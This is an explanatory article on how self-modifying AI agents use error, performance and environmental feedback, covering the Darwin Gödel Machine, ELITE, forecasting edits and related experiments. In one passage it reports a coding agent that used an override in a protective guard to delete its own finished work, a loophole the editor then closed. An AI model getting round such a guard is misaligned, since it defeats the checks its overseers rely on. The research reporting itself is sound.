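# Feedback and iterative correction in AI systems that modify themselves

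## What is a self-modifying AI system, and what is its feedback loop?

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own instructions, memory, program code, or the numbers inside its model. The idea dates to at least 1947, when Alan Turing described a machine that would learn from experience by altering its own instructions. For decades afterwards, researchers built programs that did something similar in narrow domains. The systems of 2025 and 2026 start from a large language model, a neural network that learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such models now write working code. An AI system consists of code, text and numbers, so a model that can write these can also rewrite the system it is part of.

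The *weights* are the numbers inside a model that store what it learned in training. The *harness* (called a scaffold in some papers) is the program around the model, made up of prompts, tools, memory and the control logic that determines what happens next. A model and a harness together make an *agent*, which can open files, run commands and act on the results.

### Revising an answer and revising oneself

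Most correction in AI systems does not involve self-modification. When a coding agent's function fails a test, for example, the agent reads the error and fixes the function, but it starts the next task unchanged. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness. It uses a separate symbol, X, for the temporary state of a task, such as the conversation so far, half-finished plans and working notes. Fixing the function changes only X, which the system normally discards when the task ends. Self-modification changes θ or Σ, so every later task starts with a different agent.

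A *self-edit* is a lasting change that an AI system makes to its own instructions, memory, code or weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) used the term more narrowly, for training data and settings that a model writes to retrain itself. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) broadens it to any executable procedure a system uses to try to change its future version. The *editor* is the model or agent that writes the edit, often the system itself but sometimes a separate model. The version before an edit is the *parent*, and the version after it is the *child*.

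An experiment in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the distinction matters in practice. An agent built on an open model with 27 billion weights solved 38.8% of 165 assistant tasks at the first attempt. Letting it try each task three times raised the share by 10.9 percentage points, but the agent kept nothing from those attempts for later use. In the paper's method, the agent writes down a lesson after each failure and trains it into a small add-on set of weights, which it can load again later. This raised the share to 55.8%. Some of the 17-point gain comes from retrying, since the agent got another attempt at tasks it had just failed. The better evidence of a lasting change is that lessons from the easier tasks raised success on harder, unseen ones by 10.5 points.

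### What a system can edit

Instructions are the easiest part of a system to change. In *SePO* (2026), a "prompt agent" rewrites other agents' instructions and its own. The best instructions the search found for the prompt agent include a step for finding regressions and tracing them to the added sentences that caused them. A *regression* is a task that the parent version did correctly and the child version gets wrong.

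Memory can be as simple as a text file. Kansal and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent condenses its reflections into a shared file called Skills.md and loads the file when a similar task comes up. This version performed worse than storing the lessons in the model's weights.

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), the same model solved a batch of 60 tasks, then read the complete records of those runs and edited its harness, the code that runs it. Over five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol expanded its harness from 49 lines to 430, including code that cuts off overlong outputs and condenses old history. Its score rose by about 5 points on *held-out tasks*, which played no part in writing edits or choosing among them. After the same five rounds, GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, scored lower than it had with its original harness.

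Weights are the hardest part for a system to modify, because nobody can read them the way one reads code. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and to its graded answers on mathematics problems. Its best edit raised one internal setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type. Fewer of its answers then ran past the length limit, and accuracy on 490 held-out problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. That model edited its weights directly, whereas the model in Zweiger and colleagues' system writes training examples, which an ordinary training procedure uses to produce new weights.

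### Three kinds of feedback

Suppose an agent edits its own file-search tool. The old tool is slow because it reads every file in full, so the new one skips any file larger than a megabyte. The new tool crashes on its first call, with an error message about an undefined variable on line 12. The agent uses the message to find and repair the fault. The message is an example of *error feedback*, which is evidence about one particular failure. Failed tests and logs can also provide error feedback.

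Next the agent runs 50 practice tasks. The parent solved 30 of them and the child solves 33. This is *performance feedback*, a score over many tasks that shows how well a version does but not why. The faster search may leave more time for the rest of the work, or the child may have been lucky three times.

A week later, a user complains that the agent wrongly told her that her contract has no termination clause. The search had skipped the contract because it is a four-megabyte file. Her complaint is *environmental feedback*, which comes from how tools, users, simulators or machines respond to the system's actions where it is used. None of the 50 practice tasks involved a large file, so rerunning them would not have revealed the fault.

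The categories of feedback overlap in some cases. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own weights to get better at acting in an environment. The environment's response to each action is environmental feedback, and the share of tasks the agent completes over thousands of episodes is performance feedback from the same environment.

### Looking at the result

A *feedback loop* is the cycle of proposing an edit, applying it, observing the result and using that result to decide what to do next. A system that stops after applying the edit doesn't find out whether the edit worked. In the invented case, such a system would have installed a search tool that crashes on the first call, and then needed that tool to write its next edit.

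Observing a result without using it is hardly better. Fan and colleagues gave the same task and tools to smaller models of the same family. The 9-billion-weight model added random noise to parts of itself, ran 18 tests, and submitted an edit that the tests did not support. Its accuracy on problems from outside the session fell from 47.5% to 0.0%. It had tested only on problems that its unedited version already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a regression. The 27-billion-weight model dropped edits that did worse in testing. In five of the first eight sessions in which it also got a final check on reserved problems, it withdrew its edit and stayed unchanged. Because the models differ in size, this comparison does not separate the use of feedback from general ability. The paper is also a preprint by the people who devised the method.

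The tests in those sessions were *paired tests*, in which parent and child work on the same tasks with the same random seeds, the starting numbers that fix the element of chance in a model's output. For each task i, let dᵢ be the child's share of correct answers minus the parent's. The measured effect of the edit is the mean of dᵢ over all m tasks, and its standard error is √(Σ(dᵢ − mean)² / (m(m − 1))). A task that is easy for both versions adds nothing to the difference, which makes a small real effect easier to see. Pairing also shows whether the rise from 30 to 33 solved tasks came from three repairs, or from thirteen repairs and ten regressions.

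Whichever test is used, the system needs a way to act on the result. A *gate* is a check that a child must pass before it replaces its parent or is stored. Xu uses a light gate that requires an edit to change only the harness, stay under a limit on new lines, and complete a trial run with a dummy model. This gate does not consider the score. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) uses a stricter rule for weights, accepting an edit only if it passes a fixed external check on problems hidden from the editor.

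### One turn of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Much of the later work on self-editing agents refers back to the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in May 2025 in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, but the DGM relies on tests instead of proofs. The system keeps an *archive* of earlier versions from which later edits can start. The archive initially holds a single coding agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor that can only overwrite whole files. The agent's language model stays frozen, so the self-edits change only the harness code.

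A turn begins with the choice of a parent. Each agent in the archive gets a weight (in the ordinary sense of the word) of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is its benchmark score and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The chance of selection is proportional to this weight. An agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%, if neither has children yet, and four working children cut an agent's chances to a fifth. Only an agent with a perfect score drops out, so a weak version can always get another turn.

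The system then picks something for the parent to learn from, usually a random task that the parent failed. On one of the two benchmarks, it sometimes substitutes a general goal that the designers wrote, such as avoiding empty answers, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), an independent analysis of the DGM's public logs that describes this selection process. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of the failed attempt and the results of the hidden tests. It then proposes one improvement, written like a feature request that a software engineer might receive. It is instructed to make the improvement useful for coding in general, not just for the task at hand.

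The parent then implements the request in its own code, and the result is the child. One such edit let the file editor replace a chosen string, so the agent no longer had to rewrite a whole file to change a line.

The system discards any child that does not run or can no longer edit code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python software projects, only 51.3% of the children kept that basic ability. The system first tests a child on 10 SWE-bench tasks. If the child does well enough, it gets 50 more, and if it then solves over 40% and ranks among the two best in the archive, the system extends the test to 200. Children that run and can edit code enter the archive even when they score below their parents, and the parent-selection formula then chooses new parents from the archive.

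One run produced one new agent in each of 80 iterations, took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. On SWE-bench, the starting agent scored 20.0% and the best agent 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. These results are from 2025 and were obtained with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which later models have long since surpassed.

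The SWE-bench figure is not a held-out score, because the run used the same tasks to find failures and to select the best agent. The Polyglot results give some idea of how much this can matter, since the best agent there scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the run and 30.7% on the full benchmark. Testing an agent on the benchmark that wasn't used in its run is a better check on whether the improvement is real. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent from the Polyglot run showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

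The rise also looks less smooth across individual edits. By He's count, a typical edit in the SWE-bench run fixed about 7 tasks and broke about 6, out of 58. It is disputed whether the overall gain was driven by feedback about failures or by selection among many children of uneven quality.

### Two claims about the loop

Designs like these rest on the claim that a self-modifying system needs feedback, because an editor cannot reliably tell from an edit alone whether it will help. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool that suits one setup but confuses the agent in another. The quality of the feedback matters too. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, lists it and independent validation among the field's central constraints.

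Another claim is that many small edits, each tested separately, work better than one large rewrite. If the score drops after a small edit, only that edit could be responsible, and *rollback*, a return to an earlier version, is easy. But small edits tend to have small effects. The average edit in the DGM's SWE-bench run moved the score by 1.1 points, while He estimates that retesting an unchanged agent could shift it by around 3 points, so a single test of a small edit will often fail to distinguish improvement from luck. The need for feedback also doesn't determine how large edits should be, because a system could depend on feedback completely and still gain most from a single large rewrite that it tests well.

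## Can a system tell that an edit is good before testing it?

A self-modifying system that could judge an edit beforehand would need much less testing and would never have to install a bad edit to find out that it was bad. Researchers have tried to judge edits in advance through formal proof, predictions based on past edits, and close reading of the changed code.

### Proof

The Gödel machine sets the highest standard because it requires proof that a rewrite is good before making it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who built self-referential formulas in 1931. The program likewise contains a full description of itself, and it may rewrite any part of itself.

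The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning algorithm that controls a robot, and a proof searcher. The problem solver does not have to be good. The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. The axioms describe how the hardware changes from one time step to the next, what the initial program is, how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs, what resources each operation uses and which inputs count as reward. They also include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.

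A further axiom fixes the goal as a utility function. A typical choice is the expected sum of all rewards from the current step t to the end of the machine's life at step T:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here, s is the state of the machine, including its code, Env is the state of the environment, and r(t) is the reward at step t.

The searcher then looks for a pair: a program that would carry out a rewrite, and a proof that running it beats not running it. It builds the proof line by line. Each new line must be an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines under a rule of inference, or an observed fact about the machine's own memory, so no invalid step can slip in. The search succeeds when the last line has the form

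u(state with the switch on at t₁) > u(state with the switch off at t₁)

If the switch is on, the machine hands control to the rewriting program at time t₁; otherwise it carries on as before. Once the machine has such a theorem, it checks that t₁ has not passed, turns the switch on and runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of this inequality includes the value of every rewrite the machine might find later, because a machine that leaves the switch off keeps searching. A machine that proves the inequality has therefore also proved that it should not wait for a better rewrite. It can do this without calculating either side. Schmidhuber points out that if a rewrite would double the speed of one subroutine and take almost no time to install, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is beneficial whatever the exact utilities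 are.

A machine that must prove a rewrite helps before making it will always miss some good rewrites. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and "this rewrite helps" may be one of them. The machine also misses every rewrite whose proof it cannot find with its limited time and memory, and in practice this is the tighter limit. In one version of the search, a proof-writing program of l instructions, each chosen from a set of K, gets a share of the search time equal to K⁻ˡ. With 10 possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets one part in 10²⁰. The machine may later find a way to speed up its search, but it has to use the original slow search to find that first improvement.

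Schmidhuber's report predates language models, but its limits explain why nobody runs a coding agent this way. Suppose an agent wants to add the sentence "run the tests before you finish" to its own prompt. Axioms could describe the model in principle, because it is arithmetic on known numbers. But the theorem would have to cover how billions of weights respond to the new sentence combined with every task the agent might receive, and no known way of working that out is much shorter than running the model. The environment is even harder to describe, because the axioms would have to state what users will ask for and which answers will be right. A designer could assume a probability distribution over tasks, but the proof would then be only as reliable as that assumption.

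Even the Gödel machine can rely partly on observation. One of its instructions reads part of the machine's memory and adds the contents to the proof as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

### Prediction

Forecasting what an edit will do is much easier than proving that it is good, and the forecast can be checked afterwards. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, made this check part of the feedback loop. Their system used GPT-5.4 to solve the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, analyse the logs and edit the harness. For each edit, the model had to record the failure that prompted it, the suspected cause, the tasks that the edit should fix and the tasks that it might break. After the next round of tasks, the system compared these lists with the results and rolled back edits that had not had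 the predicted benefit. Over ten rounds, the score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, measured on the same tasks that guided the edits.

Two numbers describe how good the forecasts were. Precision is the share of the named tasks that did change as forecast. Recall is the share of the tasks that changed which the editor had named. Lin and colleagues compare both with random guessing, averaged over nine rounds:

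| Forecast | Precision | Precision by chance | Recall | Recall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits will fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits will break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The second row is based on small counts. The editor predicted 43 regressions, of which 5 occurred, and failed to predict another 40. Random guessing would have got two or three of the 43 right and, by a rough calculation, had about a one in ten chance of getting at least five, so the editor may have had no real ability to predict regressions.

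The editor's forecasts of fixes were only modestly better than informed guessing. They were right 33.7% of the time, about five times the chance figure, but the chance figures match guesses spread over all 89 tasks. For regressions, 45 in nine rounds is 5 per round, and 5 out of 89 is 5.6%. Only a failing task can be fixed, though, and the editor knew which tasks had failed. By the same arithmetic, about six tasks went from failing to passing in an average round, when about a quarter of all attempts were failing. Guesses made only among the failing tasks would therefore have been right perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the time.

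One edit shows how a sensible prediction can go wrong. In the sixth round, the editor extended a guard in the agent's command-line tool so that, once a task had passed its final check, the guard blocked commands that would overwrite the finished work. The editor predicted that this would fix a statistics task and a web server setup task. The statistics task started to pass, but the web server task failed both of its attempts in the seventh round. The agent had built a working site and then deleted the web page to tidy up, using an override that the guard offered. The editor found this loophole in the logs and closed it, and the task passed both attempts in the next round.

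Regressions are probably harder to foresee because the editor works from the log of a particular failure and has no such log for tasks that currently succeed. Edits also interact, as Lin and colleagues found when they tested components of the final harness by adding each one separately to the original harness. The memory file raised the score by 5.6 percentage points, the tools by 3.3 and the middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) by 2.2, a total of 11.1, while the system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The complete harness raised the score by only 7.3 points, partly because several components pushed the agent towards the same final checks, and repeating them used up its turns on long tasks. On the 30 hardest tasks, the memory file alone reached 63.3%, ten points more than the complete harness. To predict what an edit will break, the editor therefore has to predict how it will interact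 with the rest of the harness.

Forecasting might improve with practice. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a separate forecaster to HyperAgents, a successor of the DGM in which the agent that writes edits can also edit itself. The forecaster is a short program that calls a language model with fixed weights. It reads the proposed code change, the parent's results and the record of earlier edits. It estimates the probability of each of four outcomes for each coding task: the child's patch passes the tests, the patch fails them, the run does not finish, or the run ends without a patch. If the predicted score, corrected for the forecaster's usual bias, is below the parent's score, the editor gets one chance to revise the edit. The system then tests the child regardless of the forecast.

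Every five generations, the editor also rewrites the forecaster's code and instructions. The new forecaster replaces the old one only if it predicts the outcomes of the next five edits better. Xie and colleagues measure this with the Brier loss, Σ(p − o)², where p is the probability given to an outcome and o is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that gives all four outcomes the same probability scores 0.75. In one update that the paper describes in detail, the loss on later edits fell from 0.617 to 0.595, so the forecasts were somewhat better than equal probabilities but still far from perfect.

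In the coding runs, rewritten forecasters beat their predecessors on later edits in 19 of 28 comparisons. Over whole runs in four domains, the last forecaster's loss was between 8.7% and 24.4% lower than the first one's. This second test used edits from the first five generations, which the later forecasters may have learned from, so the 19 of 28 result is more reliable evidence. The forecasters used the edit itself, not only the parent's record. In the runs on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, forecasts made with the code change had a loss about 16% lower than forecasts made without it.

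Whether the forecasts produced better agents is less clear. On 166 held-out coding tasks, the agents chosen from runs with forecasts gained 13.25 points over the starting agent, against 5.42 for plain HyperAgents. But revising an edit helps even without a forecast. Much of the advantage disappeared when Xie and colleagues had the editor revise every draft once without one. The system with forecasts led this version by 4.4 points (95% interval −6.5 to 9.3) on the best score found so far, averaged over the run. When both used the same amount of computation, the lead shrank to 1.2 points. Five runs of each kind are too few to determine whether the forecasts added anything.

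The clearest success among their examples involved a fault that a routine syntax check would also have found. A draft edit had left some instructions outside the quotation marks of a text string, so the program would not run. The forecaster put the chance of an unfinished run at 88% for every task. The editor then repaired the string, and the child solved 11 tasks.

### Inspection

The strongest evidence that a system can do without task feedback comes from *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, a preprint by Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026). Their system, ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), decides what to keep by reading code and never runs a new version on benchmark tasks while it is evolving.

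Each generation starts from a single parent. A language model reads the parent's source code and a short history of earlier edits, then proposes seven improvements, each aimed at one specific weakness in the code. The agent implements the seven separately, so each trial child differs from the parent in one respect. Basic checks remove children that do not work as programs. The agent then reads summaries of all the remaining edits and the full code of a few, usually one to three. It looks for parts that complement, duplicate or contradict each other, and writes a new child that combines the compatible ones. This merged child becomes the next parent if it passes a stricter set of checks; otherwise the old parent stays.

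In one generation, a trial edit made the command-line tool report whether a command had failed, but the tool still hung when a command printed a lot of text. Another edit fixed the hanging but did not report failures. The merged tool reported failures and did not hang. The agent can also spot a flaw while merging. In a different run, a trial edit let the file editor accept near matches when replacing text. If asked to replace a setting called timeout_s in a file that did not contain it, this version would have overwritten timeout_ms. The merged version ignored only differences in trailing spaces, so it would not have made that mistake.

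Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which judges an agent by how well its descendants do. All three started from the same simple agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and the HGM learned from results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks in existing codebases. No run used the other two benchmarks, which had 50 tasks each. The figures are averages of three runs.

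| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 62.7% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 70.9% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 72.8% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 76.1% |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE came within one task of the DGM and two of the HGM, although both of those systems had practised on the test tasks. On the other benchmarks, ELITE improved clearly while the other two stayed about where they had started, which suggests that much of what they had learned was specific to the 60 tasks. The DGM's designers reported a better result in 2025, when the agent from their SWE-bench run doubled the starting score on Polyglot. ELITE was also much faster and cheaper, taking about 5 hours and $8 per run, against 43 hours and $45 for the DGM, which ran 810 task evaluations.

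With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro (45.6%, against 50.0% for the DGM and 48.3% for the HGM) but again did best on the other two benchmarks, where the DGM and the HGM had only one run each.

These results show that an agent can improve a lot without seeing any benchmark scores, but they do not show that reading code is a better way to judge an edit than testing it. ELITE differs from the DGM in several ways, most importantly in that it merges edits, whereas the DGM picks whole agents to build on. Ren and colleagues also ran versions of ELITE that kept the seven trial children but chose one of them instead of merging. When a language model chose by reading, the average over the three benchmarks was 71.8%, or 67.7% when it compared the children in pairs. When the system chose by running all seven on 30 tasks, the average was 74.6%, with 91.7% on SWE-bench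 Pro. Among the variants that picked one child, the one that tested did better, and ELITE's lead over that variant seems to come from merging. Each variant had only one run, and the paper does not report a version that both merges and tests edits.

ELITE still uses some feedback. Its checks compile the changed files, import the agent and load its tools. The stricter set also runs the merged child in short trials to check that every tool call gets its matching reply, that messages arrive in the right order and that the agent stops when it should. These checks provide error feedback, since the system executes the code and acts on what goes wrong. The agent that writes the edits can also run code from a command line as it works.

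When Ren and colleagues removed both sets of checks, the average fell from 76.1% to 52.0% over three runs, more than ten points below the agent's score before any self-modification. This is probably because a single broken child, once accepted, becomes the parent of all later children. Broken children are not rare, and they can look like any other edit before someone runs them. In the first generation that produced an accepted child, six of the seven trial children would have solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the seventh would have solved 3.3%.

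Inspection also works best on faults that are visible in the code. The starting agent had many of these. Its editor could only replace whole files, and its command line cut off anything that ran for more than two minutes. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the first accepted child raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and all later ones together added 5 points. They suggest that once the obvious defects are gone, the remaining faults will depend more on how the agent behaves on real tasks. One such fault is the file-search tool's skipping of every file over a megabyte. Anyone could read the limit in the code, but only someone who knew about the four-megabyte contract would see that it mattered. However, ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro and by 8 and 6 points on the other benchmarks,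 though only in a single run.

The scores are not very precise. With 60 tasks, each task is worth 1.7 points, and a different sample of 60 could easily move a score of 85% by four or five points. Repeating the run three times on the same tasks does not reduce that uncertainty.

Some accepted edits made the agent worse. In the closely examined run, five merged children passed the checks over ten generations, but two of them scored lower than the version they replaced when the researchers tested the saved versions after the run. ELITE had no scores to compare, so both times it kept building from the weaker agent.

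## What do error, performance and environmental feedback each contribute?

With even a rough test score, ELITE could have gone back to the better agent both times. Performance feedback can thus determine which edits a system keeps. Environmental feedback can show whether the practice tasks resemble real ones. Error feedback can steer what the editor writes, though the evidence that it does is weaker than one might expect.

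### Error feedback

Most systems show the editor a failure before it writes an edit, on the assumption that it will fix what it has seen. If the child then solves the failed task, this doesn't prove that the assumption was right, because the edit may have made the agent better at everything. He separates these possibilities with a measure called *directedness*. Suppose that a parent fails 30 tasks and the editor sees the log of one of them, e, picked at random. For each task t, let Y(t) be 1 if the child solves it and 0 if it does not. Then

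d = Y(e) − (average of Y over the parent's other failures)

and directedness is the average of d over many edits. If a child solves task e and 3 of the other 29, d is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If it solves the same 3 but not task e, d is −0.10. Since the choice of e is random, e is on average no easier than the other failures. Directedness should therefore be close to zero if the log has no influence on what the edit repairs.

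The DGM picks failures at random, so its public logs allow this test. Across six runs, He found 145 edits that allowed the comparison. The children solved the task that had prompted the edit 8.3% of the time, and the parent's other failures 11.6% of the time. The difference of −3.3 points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0) is no evidence that the logs influenced the edits. By He's calculation, the test had an 89% chance of detecting an 8-point advantage, so a strong effect would probably have shown up. He also looked for a broader effect on other tasks in the same programming language or software project, and found none.

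The DGM's design may explain this result. Its proposals are meant to be generally useful, and the agent that implements them never sees the failure. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures from two software projects led to the same proposal, to let the file editor change a range of lines. Such an edit can be valuable without being more likely to fix the task that prompted it. Many failures may also be impossible to fix by editing the harness. About 17% of an agent's failures in that run had a clear sign of a harness fault, such as an empty answer or a loop after the context limit, though He points out that the harness may have caused some of the others.

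Goals written by the DGM's designers did not clearly do better than failure logs. Edits with such a goal raised the SWE-bench score by 0.34 points on average, and edits prompted by a failure log raised it by 0.33. One of the goals was "solve empty patches". Among working children that went through the longer test, every one whose parent had this goal left fewer tasks unanswered than its parent did. But this comparison leaves out the attempts that produced no working agent. Over all attempts, the goal raised the chance of getting a working child with fewer empty answers by 10 percentage points, which could easily be luck (p = 0.21).

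#### When the editor sees the failure itself

In a first controlled study, He gave the editor a more direct view of a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short set of instructions. The same model then saw one question it had got wrong, its own response and the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. This time the feedback did steer the edit. With the rewritten instructions, the model correctly answered the question it had seen 51.9% of the time, compared with 27.4% for the other questions it had got wrong with the original instructions.

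Yet their overall scores fell by 19.0 points on average, and only 4 of 27 children scored higher than the parent. The change in score is

(failures repaired − correct answers broken) / number of questions

The parent had 143 right answers and 37 wrong ones. On average, a child fixed about 10 of the wrong answers and broke about 44 of the right ones, a net loss of about 34 right answers, or 19% of the 180 total. When most of a parent's answers are already right, a careless edit can break many more answers than a repair can fix.

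Most of the damage was unrelated to the question the editor was trying to fix. A line in the original instructions told the model to keep its reasoning short and finish with "Answer:" and the result. Many children dropped or reworded this line while rewriting everything else. Of the broken answers, 30% ran into the length limit before reaching a result, 16% had the result in a different format and 12% ended without an answer line. Children that kept the line lost 4.9 points, while those that changed it lost 26.0. With a longer limit and more lenient marking, the average loss shrank to 9.8 points, so about half of it came from how He scored the answers.

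He also tested a parent with faulty instructions. Three extra rules required the model to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, write counts in words, and answer navigation questions in a form that would be marked wrong. The model ignored the navigation rule, but the other two caused many wrong answers. Children of this parent repaired the question they had been shown 60.7% of the time and the parent's other failures 24.4% of the time, and their scores rose by 5.4 points on average. Correcting one rule could repair many failures at once, and most of these children did not change the line about length and format.

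The editor could see a failure and still misunderstand it. The rule about counts led the agent to write "five" where the answer key had "5". Twelve children came from failures that this rule caused. In six of these cases, the editor concluded that the agent had failed to follow the rule, when following it was the mistake. None of the twelve children overcame the rule, and two stated it more firmly. The rounding rule was easier to diagnose, and five of the six edits prompted by a rounding failure limited the rule and repaired the question.

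Even so, the editor did better with the feedback than without it. When it was shown no failures, the children of the original parent lost 35.4 points and those of the faulty parent lost 12.4, although He tried this only three times with the original parent and four times with the faulty one.

A second study tested relevance more strictly by keeping the question to be repaired the same and changing which failure the editor saw. Qwen3-4B repaired a question 20.0 points more often after seeing that question than after seeing a similar failure from the same category (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 6.7 points and not statistically significant. In an agent that answered questions about a shop database by writing code, seeing a similar failure helped just as much as seeing the question itself, because the same faulty helper function had often caused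 both failures. A failure from an unrelated type of question was much less useful.

The editor in this study could not change the instructions on length and format, and the damage was much smaller. With Qwen3-4B, children of the fault-free parent lost at most 1.0 point on held-out questions, and none gained. The model improved on held-out questions mainly where He had planted a faulty rule. These results come from a preprint by a single researcher working with models of about four billion weights. A stronger editor might diagnose failures better and do less damage.

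#### Wrong feedback and broader feedback

If the particular failure matters so little to the overall score, false information about it might do little harm. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered questions, received feedback and rewrote its own prompt. The questions came from three sets: graduate-level science, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with made-up operators. In some runs, the researchers replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three sets.

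Feedback without answers was worse than feedback with correct answers only on the puzzles, and only when each new prompt replaced the old one without being tested. Melcer and colleagues think the rewriting mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step, not concluding "unknown" and staying under the length limit. A wrong answer can prompt the same advice as a right one because it still shows, for example, that a puzzle has a definite solution.

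The experiment could have missed moderate harm. With 30 runs per condition, each comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. Where the system tested several prompts and kept the best, there were only five runs per condition, and the chance was 12%. Feedback of some kind did help, since the model did worse on the puzzles and the arithmetic when it tried to improve its prompt without seeing any questions.

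These results are compatible with those of He, who measured whether an edit repaired the failure that prompted it, whereas Melcer and colleagues measured accuracy on other questions. An edit can be specific to one failure and help with nothing else, while general advice can raise accuracy whichever failure prompted it.

Raising the overall score therefore requires finding faults that many tasks share, which are hard to identify from a single log. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, MGM, that builds on the HGM and can give the editor more than one log to compare. Sometimes the editor changes an agent after seeing a single failure, as in the HGM. At other times it sees the same agent's logs from two tasks, which makes a recurring fault easier to spot, or the logs of two agents from different branches of the archive that tried the same task. If one of those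 two agents succeeded, the editor looks for what it did differently and adapts that to the failing agent's code. These comparisons need no extra test runs because the logs are already in the archive.

Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. An agent consists of many components, and a task succeeds only if all the components it needs are working. The chance that an edit repairs a fault is

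s × (share of suspected components that are faulty)

where s is the chance that the editor succeeds once it has picked a faulty component. Suppose a failed task needs five components, one of which is faulty. An editor with only this log has a one in five chance of picking the right one. If a second task fails because of the same fault, and the two tasks have only two components in common, the chance rises to one in two. The argument assumes that the two failures do share a fault. In simulations where the comparison made a repair no more likely, MGM did no better than the HGM.

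Both systems used the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and each had 200 task runs and 24 edits. Liu and colleagues then tested the agents that had practised on Polyglot on two benchmarks that neither system had used:

| Test | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks used in the run | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, tasks used in the run | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
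| SWE-bench Pro, after practice on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after practice on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Polyglot result is striking, and the gains on the unused benchmarks suggest that some of MGM's edits are generally useful. It is hard to tell how much the comparisons contributed. The lead on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks out of 60, and the system ran only a few times because each run was expensive. MGM's method for selecting the next test also gives priority to tasks that earlier agents failed, while the HGM's does not. Without the comparison between two agents, MGM could still compare two tasks, but it scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the HGM's 77.9%. Either the two kinds of comparison only help in combination, or scores vary by several points from run to run.

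### Performance feedback

The case for performance feedback is easier to make, because Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM with most of that feedback removed. In one variant, the system always edited the latest working agent, regardless of its score. It still read failure logs and wrote proposals in the same way. After 80 attempts on SWE-bench, its best score had risen only from 20% to about 23%, while the full DGM reached 50%. In another variant, the system kept the archive and still selected parents by score, but the starting agent made all the edits, even to its much-changed descendants. This variant reached 39%.

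Zhang and colleagues conclude that the archive and self-editing are both essential, and He went further, asking whether selection alone could account for the rise even if the average edit was worthless. If ten edits have true effects drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points, which is He's estimate for the DGM, the best of them will on average be about ten points better than the parent. A system that can recognise the best edit, even imperfectly, can start the next round from it.

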